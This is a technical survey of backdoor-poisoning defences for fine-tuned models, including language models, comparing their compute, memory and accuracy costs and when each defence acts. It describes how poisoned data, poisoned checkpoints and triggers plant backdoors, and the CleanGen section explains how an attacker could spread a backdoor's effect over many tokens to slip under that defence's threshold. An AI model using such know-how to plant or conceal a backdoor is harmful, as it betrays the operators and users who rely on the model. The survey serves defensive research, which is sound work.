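With LoRA, ordinary training takes about four operations instead of six, because it doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights. This agrees with the estimate of 67% in Hugging Face's guide. An extra forward pass still takes two operations, so it adds 50% instead of 33%.

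These counts cover only arithmetic operations, and they leave out the part of a language model's computation that grows with the length of the text. Running time also depends on how fast the computer loads and alters the data and how fully it uses its processors.

### A second view of every image

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, describe a defence for fine-tuning multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. For each training image, the program makes a second version in which it masks, shuffles or replaces with noise a random patch covering 1–5% of the area. Both versions go through the model, and the training loss has four parts:

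$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{cv-dis}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}$$

The patch term keeps the model's internal features similar for the two versions. The cross-view term penalises the model if its word probabilities are too similar, because a backdoored model tends to give the attacker's fixed answer whatever happens to the rest of the image. The last term discourages overconfident predictions.

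Fang and colleagues say the defence takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and attribute this to "an additional forward pass". A forward pass alone would add only a third, or half if most of the weights are frozen. Doubling the computation makes sense if the second version also has a backward pass, and the formulas suggest that it does. The patch and cross-view terms both depend on the model's response to the second version, and nothing in them stops gradients from flowing through it. They also report that memory use rises because the program stores intermediate results for both versions, which it would need only for a backward pass. The twofold figure is therefore probably right, although it is an estimate and not a measured time.

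Almost all of the added computation comes from the second version of the image and very little from the number of loss terms, so using the patch term alone would take nearly as much computation as using all three. In a test against BadNets, the patch term alone cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%, and adding the other two cut it to 48.7%.

The defence doubles the computation but gives only modest protection. Across six attacks on OpenFlamingo, a model that writes captions for photographs, the attack success rate fell from at least 96.7% to between 27.1% and 58.6%. On images without a trigger, the model's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people, fell from 98.9 to 89.4. The cross-view term may cause some of that loss, because it pushes apart the model's predictions for an image with and without a small patch, even though a trigger-free image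 should get much the same caption either way. Fang and colleagues argue that the effect on normal images is small because their captions vary anyway.

### Extra training stages

DBD, which first trains a feature extractor without labels, replaces one training run with three stages. Huang and colleagues report that the self-supervised stage takes roughly four times as much computation as standard training, training the small classifier takes 60% as much, and the semi-supervised stage takes twice as much. They don't say whether these figures are per epoch or for a whole stage, but only the per-epoch reading is plausible. The classifier stage lasts just ten epochs and leaves most of the network frozen, so it can't take 60% as much computation as a complete training run.

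On their ImageNet subset, where ordinary training lasts 90 epochs, the total comes to

$$\frac{4\times100+0.6\times10+2\times80}{90}=\frac{566}{90}\approx 6.3$$

On CIFAR-10 the last stage is longer, at 190 epochs, and the total is equivalent to 786 ordinary epochs, which would be 3.9 times the computation of a 200-epoch recipe. Huang and colleagues had already shortened the first stage from 1,000 epochs to 100. At its original length, that stage alone would have taken as much computation as 44 ordinary runs on ImageNet.

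Their figures also show that the operation count is too low here. The self-supervised stage processes two altered copies of each image, so the count implies a factor of two, but they report four. The classifier stage needs only a forward pass through the frozen extractor, which implies about a third, but they report 60%. Loading and altering images takes the same time whether or not a backward pass follows, which may explain part of the gap.

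Other researchers have also found DBD slow. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports that DBD took an average of 18,988 seconds (5.3 hours) on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,150 seconds for the paper's own defence, NONE. If NONE takes at least as long as ordinary training, DBD took at least six times as long as ordinary training in that test. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports that DBD took eight times as long on ImageNet as the paper's own method.

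ABL was the fastest of the three defences timed in the same paper, with totals of 2,275 to 3,855 seconds on three data sets. One total of 3,200 seconds is the sum of three times, presumably 740 seconds for ABL's early training, 2,450 for its normal training and 10 for its unlearning. Unlearning is so quick because it uses only the 1% of images that ABL isolated. If ABL follows its original schedule of 100 epochs, with unlearning in the last 20, it takes about as much compute as 80 ordinary epochs, which is less than training without a defence.

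### Five methods timed side by side

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful timings because it tests several defences and an undefended baseline on the same task. The task is to forecast the next values of many parallel series, or channels, such as readings from traffic sensors. The attacker overwrites short stretches of some channels with a trigger and changes the values that follow. In the main tests, the attack affected 3% of time steps and 30% of channels.

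TimeGuard tries to train only on trustworthy stretches, and it judges each channel separately. Its procedure has four steps:

1. The defender trains a helper model of the same design for ten epochs to predict the past from the future. The attacker's pattern only links a trigger to what comes after it, so poisoned stretches are harder to predict backwards.
2. The program measures how closely each stretch resembles its nearest neighbours. Poisoned stretches tend to be unusually alike.
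3. It keeps the stretches that rank in the best 20% on both tests, and trains the forecasting model on them for ten epochs.
4. Over the next 90 epochs, it gradually enlarges this trusted pool to half of the data, using the model's loss and the neighbour test together.

The distance to the neighbours is an average over the K most similar stretches,

$$S(x_i)=\frac1K\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_K(i)}\big(1-r(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

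where r is a correlation that gives the most weight to the moment where the past meets the future.

These are the training times in seconds for three forecasting models on PEMS03, a set of traffic data:

| Training | SimpleTM | FEDformer | TimesNet | Average | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 1,621 | 2,340 | 2,442 | 2,134 | 1.00 |
| ABL | 740 | 1,409 | 2,038 | 1,395 | 0.65 |
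| PDB | 2,378 | 3,441 | 3,399 | 3,073 | 1.44 |
| TimeGuard | 2,454 | 3,411 | 4,250 | 3,372 | 1.58 |
| ESTI | 5,563 | 10,347 | 11,253 | 9,054 | 4.24 |

All five used the same amount of memory. ABL was again faster than ordinary training, by more than its short unlearning stage would explain. It was also nearly useless here, as was ESTI, which took over six times as long. Both rely on the training loss to find poisoned data, and in forecasting the losses on clean and poisoned data become similar within a few epochs.

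PDB, the method that uses the defender's own trigger, worked better. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the forecasts on triggered inputs were from the attacker's target, where a larger distance is better. Across three attacks, the distance averaged 15.6 without a defence, 34.4 with PDB and 67.2 with TimeGuard. TimeGuard took 10% more training time than PDB, roughly doubled the distance and, unlike PDB, needs no trusted clean data.

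TimeGuard's effect on forecasts from clean inputs depends on the data. On PEMS03 the error rose by 0.3% to 2.5%, compared with 5.6% to 11% for PDB. On weather data the error fell slightly. On ETTm1, another standard data set, it rose by 8% under one attack and 14% under another, about the same as with PDB.

The helper model accounts for only a small part of TimeGuard's overhead. It trains for ten epochs and the main model for 100, so it should add about 10%, but the measured overhead was 58%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the overhead mainly to the multi-stage procedure and the neighbour distances. If the program compares every stretch of data with every other, doubling the data quadruples the number of comparisons but only doubles the computation for ordinary training. The correlation between two stretches depends on the data and not on the model, so the program can calculate the correlations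 once and look them up whenever the trusted pool changes.

The relative overhead also depends on the size of the model. The neighbour search takes the same amount of computation for a small network as for a forecaster built on a large language model, which takes far longer to train. The overhead should therefore be proportionally lower on a large model, perhaps much closer to the helper model's 10%. However, TimeGuard also needs the model's loss on candidate stretches, and any extra forward passes to calculate it would take more computation on a larger model.

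### Why private training needs more memory

DP-SGD has to limit the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. Ordinary training doesn't need separate gradients, because it can add up each layer's contributions as it goes. For an image classifier with 11 million parameters, the averaged gradient takes about 44 megabytes at four bytes per number, while separate gradients for 256 images take 11.3 gigabytes. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, separate gradients for only 16 examples would take 256 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

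Huang and colleagues ran into memory limits when they compared DP-SGD with DBD. They ran the other baseline defences on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, but used one with 32 gigabytes to train a DenseNet-121 network on photographs of faces with DP-SGD. They explain that their version of the network wasn't designed to save memory, so DP-SGD was only part of the reason for using the larger card.

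A program can avoid storing the separate gradients because clipping requires only their lengths. Suppose a layer receives the input a_t at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The example's gradient for the layer's weights is the sum of the products g_t a_tᵀ, and its squared length is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}\Big\rVert^2=\sum_{s,t}(g_s\cdot g_t)(a_s\cdot a_t)$$

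The right-hand side uses only the vectors g and a. With a single token, if a has length 3 and g has length 2, the weight gradient has length 6, which the program can calculate without writing out the gradient's entries. For a layer 4,096 wide and a 500-token example, the program works with 250,000 pairs of tokens instead of 16.8 million gradient entries. The advantage disappears for texts of several thousand tokens because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

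In this method, called ghost clipping, the program first finds the lengths, then multiplies each example's loss by the right factor and runs a second backward pass. The forward pass and two backward passes take 2 + 4 + 4 operations, about 1.67 times as many as ordinary training, plus the work for the lengths. A program that keeps the vectors from the first backward pass can avoid most of the second, but it needs more memory.

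LoRA is a simpler way to save memory, because DP-SGD has to clip gradients only for the weights being trained. With 20 million trainable weights, the separate gradients for a batch of 16 take 640 megabytes instead of 256 gigabytes. So with modern implementations, private training needn't be much slower than ordinary training, and its loss of accuracy is usually the larger problem.

### The hidden cost of choosing settings

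Reported running times normally cover a single run with settings already chosen. Searching for those settings can take more computation than the defence itself.

ABL's speed is misleading because it leaves out the search for a loss threshold, which separates fast-learned from slow-learned examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that the threshold works differently for each attack, so the paper's comparison uses the best of six values. If one ABL run takes 0.65 times as long as ordinary training, six runs take 3.9 times as long. DBD needed no such search in Huang and colleagues' tests, where they kept the labels of half the images in every case. With the search included, ABL requires computation of the same order as DBD.

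For DP-SGD, Huang and colleagues tried nine noise levels and kept the one with the largest gap between clean accuracy and attack success rate. On CIFAR-10 the best level was 0.5 for BadNets and 0.3 for Blended, which gave clean accuracies of only 44% and 53%. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they would have to run this search against test backdoors they planted themselves, training on several poisoned data sets as well as at several noise levels.

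Tuning TimeGuard involves searching over two values for each of two settings. Running all four combinations in full would raise its relative computation from 1.58 to 6.3. Nguyen and colleagues found that one of the settings, the number of neighbours, made almost no difference, so a defender could fix that setting and halve the number of runs.

Ordinary training also needs tuning, but a company that fine-tunes models regularly has usually done it already. A fair comparison sets the extra runs the defence requires against those the company would have made anyway.

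### How to compare running times

Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed report execution time. Their own experiments give some idea of the computation involved. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average. Including preparation and failed attempts, the project used a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

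In tests by Abad and colleagues, three defences, including PDB, didn't finish within ten hours. Runs on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs, often hit limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Abad and colleagues attribute this to clustering and repeated optimisation, which scale poorly with dataset size. Comparing every pair of 50,000 images, for example, produces 1.25 billion distances, which fit in 5 gigabytes. A million images produce 400 times as many, which need 2,000 gigabytes.

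PDB's timeout is consistent with the forecasting tests, where it used 1.44 times as much computation as ordinary training. PDB produced results on Abad and colleagues' smaller image sets, so it probably timed out on ImageNet-1K. If ordinary training there takes eight hours, a defence with a 44% overhead will miss a ten-hour limit. A timeout therefore shows that a method is impractical under a given budget, but it is little guide to the method's overhead unless we also know how long ordinary training takes.

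Times from different papers are just as hard to interpret. NONE took 3,150 seconds in one paper and ABL took 3,200 in another, but they may not be equally fast on the same hardware. If defence A takes 60 minutes on one graphics card and defence B takes 90 minutes on a card half as fast, A would need about 120 minutes on B's card, so B is the faster method. The number of cards, batch size, numerical precision and number of epochs can change the result in the same way. Even within one paper, Huang and colleagues used two cards and a faster mixed-precision format for DBD's first stage on the face photographs, and a single card for most other experiments.

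Running times are much easier to compare when divided by the time for ordinary training on the same machine. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the execution time with and without the defence on identical hardware. The ratio still depends on the model. TimeGuard's ranged from 1.46 on FEDformer to 1.74 on TimesNet, so one measurement isn't enough for a defender with a different network. The ratio can also depend on whether there is any poison. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on clean models and others slower, which is a reason to time both clean and poisoned models.

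A complete report might read: "On one card of a named type, with the same batch size, precision and number of epochs, ordinary training took 60 minutes and 40 gigabytes of memory. The defence took 95 minutes and 52 gigabytes on poisoned data, and 90 minutes on clean data, averaged over five runs. We chose its settings in four earlier runs, which took another 380 minutes." A single run on poisoned data then takes 58% longer than ordinary training, but with the earlier runs included, the company needs 475 minutes instead of 60 to produce the first model it can deploy.

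## Should a defence act before, during or after fine-tuning?

A defender can filter the data, change how the model learns, repair the finished model, or check its inputs and outputs in use. A checkpoint that is already poisoned, or a provider's interface that hides the weights, rules out some of these. Where the defender does have a choice, the four options compare as follows:

| | Filtering the data | Changing fine-tuning | Repairing the model | Checking in use |
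| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The training data | The data, the weights and the training procedure | The weights, and usually some clean data | Live inputs or outputs, and for some methods the model's word probabilities |
| Who pays | Whoever prepares the data | Whoever trains the model | Whoever deploys the model, or a repair service | Whoever runs the model, and users who wait longer |
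| How often | Once per data set, and again for additions | Every training run | Once per checkpoint | Every request |
| Backdoors it can miss | Any in the checkpoint, and poison that looks normal | Any that the model learns in an unexpected way, and some already in the checkpoint | Any that differ from those the repair was designed for | Any whose output looks ordinary |
| Cost of a false alarm | A lost example, which the defender can restore before training | A lasting loss of accuracy | Lost abilities, though the original checkpoint still exists | A blocked or altered answer |

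### Filtering the data

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can filter out poisoned data by looking at it. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The inspectors wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. They missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed both the image and its label, but over 86% when it had changed only the image, which is hardly better than the 90% that random flagging would miss.

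At those rates, people inspecting the 50,000 traffic-sign photographs from the earlier example would flag about 4,500 clean photographs and miss about 54 of the 500 poisoned ones. Some attacks on image classifiers need only 50 poisoned images. At ten seconds per photograph, the inspection would take about 139 hours. The inspectors could recheck the flagged photographs and restore some of the clean ones, but they wouldn't find the poisoned ones they had missed.

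Even a few missed poisoned examples can ruin a defence that relies on trusted clean data. Zeng and colleagues tested one poison-detection method using a set of 100 supposedly clean images. It found 99.95% of the poisoned training images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. They also tested I-BAU, a repair that fine-tunes a model to ignore triggers. It cut the attack success rate to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but the rate was 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

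Zeng and colleagues designed Metasift to pick out a clean set automatically. A model trained on clean photographs will do badly on a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Metasift therefore looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other:

$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}\ell\big(\theta^*(B),z\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}\ell(\theta,z)$$

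Here D is the whole data set, B the part used for training, and θ*(B) the weights of a model trained on B. Because trying every split would take far too long, the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small network calculates this weight from the example's loss, and the program adjusts the network by gradient descent. It repeats this with several random seeds, combines the weights, and keeps the same number of top-ranked examples from each class.

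Rare legitimate examples also have a high loss when a model has trained on everything else, so Metasift will tend to leave them out. This matters little for its intended purpose of supplying other defences with a small trusted set. Zeng and colleagues note that less than 1% of the data can be enough. But a model trained only on such a set would lose a lot of accuracy.

### Why Metasift's results differ so much

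Abad and colleagues tested defences from every stage on the same data sets, using each defence's default settings. The table gives averages over several networks and attacks, with 1% of the data poisoned. Without any defence or poison, the same networks averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet-1K accuracy | ImageNet-1K attack success |
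| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| PDB | During training | 64.8% | 36.7% | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| NAD | After training | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | In use | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

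NAD repairs a model by training its internal features to match those of a clean teacher model, and BadExpert is designed to detect triggered inputs. Some runs failed, so the averages don't all cover the same networks and attacks. This may be why BadExpert appears more accurate than an undefended model.

On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that kept accuracy high and stopped the attacks. Its accuracy averaged about 71% under each of three attacks, and none of them succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. Most other methods either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. NAD left the model with 0.1% accuracy, which is what a model would get by giving every image the same answer. The attack success rate under NAD averaged 50%, possibly because the rate for such a model is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that answer is the attacker's target.

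A defender would choose Metasift from the ImageNet-1K results alone, but not from those on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was only 12.6% even without poison. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 data poisoned, the attacks succeeded 68.3% of the time.

If Abad and colleagues trained their models on a selection of about 1% of CIFAR-100, that could explain the low accuracy of 12%. One per cent is 500 images, or five per class, which is far too few to train a classifier from scratch.

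The balance between classes could explain why the attacks succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. CIFAR-100 has 500 genuine images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the data and gives all 500 poisoned images the same false label, about half the images with that label are poisoned. At a 20% poisoning rate, the share is about 95%. Metasift takes the same number of images from every class, so it has to find a few clean images among many poisoned ones in that class.

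By that reasoning, though, Metasift should have failed on ImageNet-1K too. Each class there has about 1,300 images, so poisoning 0.5% of the data set adds about 6,400 images to the target class and leaves 83% of it poisoned. Yet the attacks almost never succeeded. A more likely explanation is that the ImageNet models started from weights already trained on clean ImageNet data. Brief training on a small selection would then barely change the model, which would keep its accuracy and never learn the backdoor. Abad and colleagues would need to repeat the test from random starting weights to check this. If this explanation is right, the ImageNet result is stronger evidence for the value of a clean starting checkpoint than for Metasift's ability to find poison.

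Abad and colleagues kept the default settings to make the comparison fair, but they say this probably led them to underestimate several defences. They also left some attacks out of the ImageNet tests because those attacks didn't work there even without a defence. All of these results are for image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

The stage at which a defence acts is a poor guide to how well it works. On CIFAR-100, PDB acts during training and NAD afterwards, yet their results are almost the same. The defender's access and the consequences of mistakes are better reasons for choosing a stage.

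### The case for acting early

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defences and found that nearly 60% act after training and 33% act during it. They argue that researchers focus on repair and neglect the earlier stages where a defence can be more effective. Their experiments only partly support this view, but there are other reasons to act early.

A defender who has the training data can compare each example with its label and with other examples. After training, that information is mixed into billions of weights. In the traffic-sign example, someone looking at the photographs might notice that every sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", whereas someone with only the finished model must search for a trigger that could be almost anything.

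Prevention also avoids having to separate the backdoor from useful abilities, because a model that never learns the backdoor has no weights that serve both. Such shared weights may explain the large losses in some language models repaired with CROW, which smooths the changes between layers.

Another advantage of changing the training procedure over filtering is that the defender doesn't have to identify each poisoned example. Strong augmentation, for instance, weakens a patch trigger wherever it appears. But the defence affects every training run, including those on clean data. To measure how much it reduces accuracy, the defender must train a second model without it. With a repair, the comparison takes much less compute because the unrepaired model already exists.

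Training-time defences can also fail badly at scales where nobody has tested them. On ImageNet-1K, ABL left accuracy at 69.7% when the data were clean but reduced it to 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, by contrast, ABL reduced accuracy more in clean twins than in poisoned models. A defender should therefore run a small trial on both clean and poisoned data before starting an expensive run.

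### Repairing a checkpoint that is already poisoned

The strongest argument for repairing a downloaded checkpoint is that prevention is no longer possible. The original training data are usually unavailable, and retraining the model from scratch would defeat the purpose of downloading it. Abbasi and colleagues point out that an attacker can also edit a model's weights directly, in which case inspecting the training data would find nothing wrong. They recommend checking who made a checkpoint and whether anyone has altered it since. A matching digital fingerprint shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but that doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in the tests by Das and colleagues.

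Most repairs require some information about the model's purpose or the attack. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 14 existing methods in *Plato's Form*. By their assessment, ten require clean data from the model's intended task, and two require knowledge of what the backdoor makes the model do. CROW is the only method that requires neither of these nor knowledge of whether the model classifies or generates text. A company that repairs models for many customers may have none of this information.

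Chen and colleagues propose a method for such a service, ProtoPurify, based on their finding that different backdoors change a model's weights in similar directions. It works in four steps:

1. The service trains pairs of models from the same base model, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, and subtracts the clean weights from the poisoned ones. Each difference is a "backdoor vector".
2. It combines these vectors into several prototypes, for example by averaging them, and chooses the prototype that best matches the customer's model.
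3. It compares the prototype with the customer's model layer by layer. The match usually becomes stronger in the later layers, so the service leaves the earlier ones alone.
4. In the remaining layers, it splits the changes that fine-tuning made into separate components and shrinks those that point in the prototype's direction.

Suppose fine-tuning has changed two weights by (3, 4), and the prototype points along the second weight. Shrinking the second change to a tenth of its size leaves (3, 0.4). This harms the model only if a useful task also depends on the second weight.

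Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPurify reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, while performance on clean inputs fell by less than 3%. These are the developers' own results, and nobody else appears to have confirmed them. The method relies on comparing the customer's model with a clean base model. If someone had poisoned the base model during pretraining, both models would contain the backdoor, so it wouldn't show up in the difference between them.

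The prototypes can be reused, so a service can prepare them once for each base model and use them to repair many customers' models. If it trains 20 pairs of models and then repairs 1,000 customers' models built on the same base, the preparation amounts to 40 training runs, or one twenty-fifth of a run per customer. A training-time defence can't spread its computation this way, because every customer has to train with it.

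A mistaken repair is also relatively easy to undo. The customer can compare the repaired model with the original on their own tasks and reject the repair if performance drops too much. It is much harder to tell whether the repair has removed an unknown backdoor.

### Checking each word as the model writes it

Some defences leave the suspect model unchanged and check its behaviour during use. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with a second language model, the reference model. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's words a very high probability, but a model without that backdoor usually doesn't.

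For each token x_t, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score from the two models' probabilities:

$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model and continues from there. For example, if the suspect model gives the word "terrible" a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 3%, the score is 30 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gives it 10%, the score is 9 and CleanGen keeps the word.

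CleanGen can never replace a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%, because no probability can exceed 100%. An attacker might exploit this by spreading a backdoor's effect over many words. If five words are each four times as probable in the suspect model as in the reference model, together they are over 1,000 times as probable, but none reaches the threshold. Even so, when Das and colleagues tested backdoors that made a model write negatively about a topic, CleanGen brought the model's tone closer to that of the original model than CROW did.

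CleanGen did well against five backdoor attacks on models with 7 billion parameters. Averaging the results over the five attacks gives this comparison with common repairs:

| Defence | Attack success | MT-Bench rating out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 5.66 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 30% | 5.65 |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 23% | 2.87 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 7% | 4.17 |
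| CleanGen | 1% | 5.68 |

Fine-tuning on clean data was especially unreliable. Against one attack spread over several turns of a conversation, it raised the attack success rate from 65% to 76%.

On requests without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. General questions like those in MT-Bench may understate the harm, because the fine-tuned and reference models broadly agree on how to answer them. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to tell customers that its returns page is called "Parcelback". The fine-tuned model gives that name a probability of 95% and the reference model gives it 0.1%, for a score of 950. CleanGen would therefore replace the name that the shop wanted the model to learn. The defender could fine-tune the reference model on the same data, but if those data are poisoned, both models might learn the backdoor.

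The reference model doesn't have to be completely clean. When Li and colleagues used reference models with backdoors from other attackers, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The method fails if the same attacker has poisoned both models. This may be hard to avoid because the two models must split text into tokens the same way, so they will often come from the same family and may share poisoned pretraining data.

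Using a second model doesn't double the time to write an answer, because a language model can check several tokens in one forward pass even though it writes them one at a time. CleanGen lets the suspect model write k tokens and then checks them together. If it finds a suspicious token, it also has to discard everything after it. Suppose each pass takes the same time and CleanGen replaces a share q of the tokens. The time relative to ordinary generation is then about

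$$\text{relative time}=\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

The numerator counts k writing passes and one checking pass, and the rest of the formula allows for discarded tokens. With q at 8.9%, the value that Li and colleagues measured, the formula predicts a shortest time at about four tokens. Their timings agree:

| Tokens checked together | Predicted relative time | Measured relative time, average of five attacks |
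| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 2.21 | 1.93 |

With four tokens, the measured ratio ranged from 1.19 to 1.50 depending on the attack. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take 12 to 15. Das and colleagues point out that the computer must also keep both models in memory. At two bytes per parameter, two 7-billion-parameter models need 28 gigabytes for their weights alone, compared with 14 for one. A company whose graphics cards have 24 gigabytes each would need a second card or a smaller reference model.

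### When does a check in use overtake the cost of training?

A check that runs while the model is in use adds computation to every request, so its total compute is lower than a training-time defence's at first and higher after enough requests. The operation counts used earlier, six per parameter per token for training and two for a forward pass, give a rough break-even point.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Ordinary training takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a defence that doubles the computation adds another 4.2 × 10¹⁸. A defence that runs a second model of the same size at inference adds 2 × (7 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so it adds as much computation as the training defence after 300 million tokens. If the company's model writes 10,000 answers a day of 500 tokens each, that takes 60 days.

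More generally, let r be the computation for training with the defence relative to ordinary training, T the number of training tokens, and P and P_ref the sizes of the main and reference models. The break-even number of tokens is

$$N=\frac{6PT\,(r-1)}{2P_{\text{ref}}}=3T\,(r-1)\,\frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}}$$

| Training-time defence | Reference model | Break-even tokens | Days at 5 million tokens a day |
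| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 10% to the computation | 7 billion parameters | 30 million | 6 |
| Doubles it | 7 billion parameters | 300 million | 60 |
| Doubles it | 1 billion parameters | 2.1 billion | 420 |
| Doubles it and needs six full runs | 7 billion parameters | 3.3 billion | 660 |

A check that runs while the model is in use may suit an internal tool with few users better, while a training-time defence may be better for a popular service that rarely changes its model. A company that fine-tunes a new model every month has to repeat the training-time defence each time, so the check's total compute might never reach that of the defence.

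This arithmetic leaves out the user's prompt, which the reference model has to read as well as the answer. If each 500-token answer follows a 1,500-token prompt, the company reaches 300 million tokens after 15 days instead of 60. The arithmetic also leaves out the text that CleanGen discards from the main model's output. At a replacement rate of 8.9%, the extra work done by the two models together is about 29% higher than in the simple count, which lowers the break-even point from 300 million answer tokens to about 230 million.

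Operations are also an imperfect measure of money or time. Adding a second model of equal size at least doubles the operations, but the measured time rose by only 30%, because processing several tokens together uses the hardware more efficiently than generating them one by one. However, the second model takes up memory even when nobody is using the service. The comparison also leaves out lost accuracy and assumes that the two defences stop the same attacks, which they generally don't.

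### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

A customer who fine-tunes through a provider's interface can only filter the data before fine-tuning and check inputs or outputs afterwards. Abad and colleagues note that the customer can't inspect the resulting model and has to use it as it is.

The customer is well placed to filter the data because they know what it should look like. A road authority, for example, knows whether its signs ever carry yellow squares, and the provider doesn't. If the customer can't inspect everything, they can concentrate on data from outside suppliers. They can't do anything at this stage about poison already in the provider's model.

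The defences a customer can run while using the model depend on what the interface allows. CleanGen needs the model's probability for each token and must be able to replace a token and continue from it. If the interface returns only finished answers, only the provider could run CleanGen, but the customer could still check whole answers or the actions an agent takes. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent monitor has a 1.73% false-alarm rate, so 10,000 legitimate commands a day would produce 173 false alarms. Each one would either interrupt the customer's work, if the monitor blocks the command, or require the customer to pay someone to review it.

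The provider can act at every stage, but it has less reason to pay for a defence if the customer bears the harm from a backdoor. It also can't easily tell which accuracy losses matter to the customer. A provider that offers a training-time defence could let customers test models trained with and without it on their own private examples. This would double the number of training runs, but customers could see how much the defence reduced accuracy.

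### Does it help to combine stages?

Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences, which act at more than one stage. A defence at one stage might catch attacks that a defence at another misses. For instance, some attackers prepare a model that behaves normally until a single bit of its stored weights changes after deployment. Filtering the data or inspecting the checkpoint would probably miss such a backdoor, but checking the model's outputs might catch its effects.

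There is little evidence on combining stages, since fewer than 5% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed do so and fewer than 1% cover every stage. In one encouraging result, Zeng and colleagues found that existing defences worked at least as well with data selected by Metasift as with clean data chosen at random. But in their experiments, a single poisoned image in the trusted set also defeated the detector, which shows that mistakes at one stage can spread to the next.

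Layered defences protect much less when they fail on the same attacks. If a filter and an output check each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 4%. If both miss the same subtle attacks, they still miss 20%. Researchers would have to test the combination, ideally against an adaptive attacker, to know which case is closer.

Combining defences can also increase the loss of accuracy. Suppose a filter removes 450 of 500 poisoned images from a set of 50,000, and the defender then runs ABL with an isolation rate of 1%. Only 50 poisoned images remain, so at least 445 of the about 495 images ABL unlearns will be clean. Without the filter, all 500 images it unlearned could have been poisoned. Trap and Replace would avoid this problem because it doesn't have to select a fixed number of suspect images.

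## How can a practitioner weigh accuracy, compute and security?

A company that knows which defences it has the access to run still has to decide which of them, if any, is worth using. It can work through the decision in five steps:

1. State who could poison what, and how many examples each of them could alter.
2. Estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm a working backdoor would do.
3. Set limits on lost accuracy and on compute before seeing any results.
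4. Measure each candidate on an unpoisoned control, or clean twin, and on models poisoned by several kinds of attack.
5. Choose the option with the lowest expected loss, counting "no defence" as an option.

It helps to set limits for accuracy, compute and security before testing any defences, because a team that has already seen the results can choose limits to suit its favourite defence.

### How likely is an attack?

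Suppose three outside suppliers each provide 2,000 of the 50,000 traffic-sign photographs, and the company starts from a checkpoint that someone else published. Any one supplier could poison up to 2,000 images, far more than the 50 that some attacks need. The publisher can't touch the photographs but could have planted a backdoor in the checkpoint. If the company puts the chance of an attack at 1% for each supplier and 2% for the publisher, and treats them as independent, the chance of at least one attack is

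$$p = 1-0.99^3\times 0.98\approx 0.049$$

or about 5%.

Those percentages are guesses, and surveys don't help much. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 practitioners. About 17% rated the likelihood of an attack on their machine-learning systems within a year as high or very high, and half rated it as low or very low. Only two described a past case of poisoning, and neither case was clearly a backdoor. One description was vague. In the other, the training data was labelled by employees of a partner company, who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Two reports from 139 volunteers can't give an annual rate, and people may not notice a backdoor that works.

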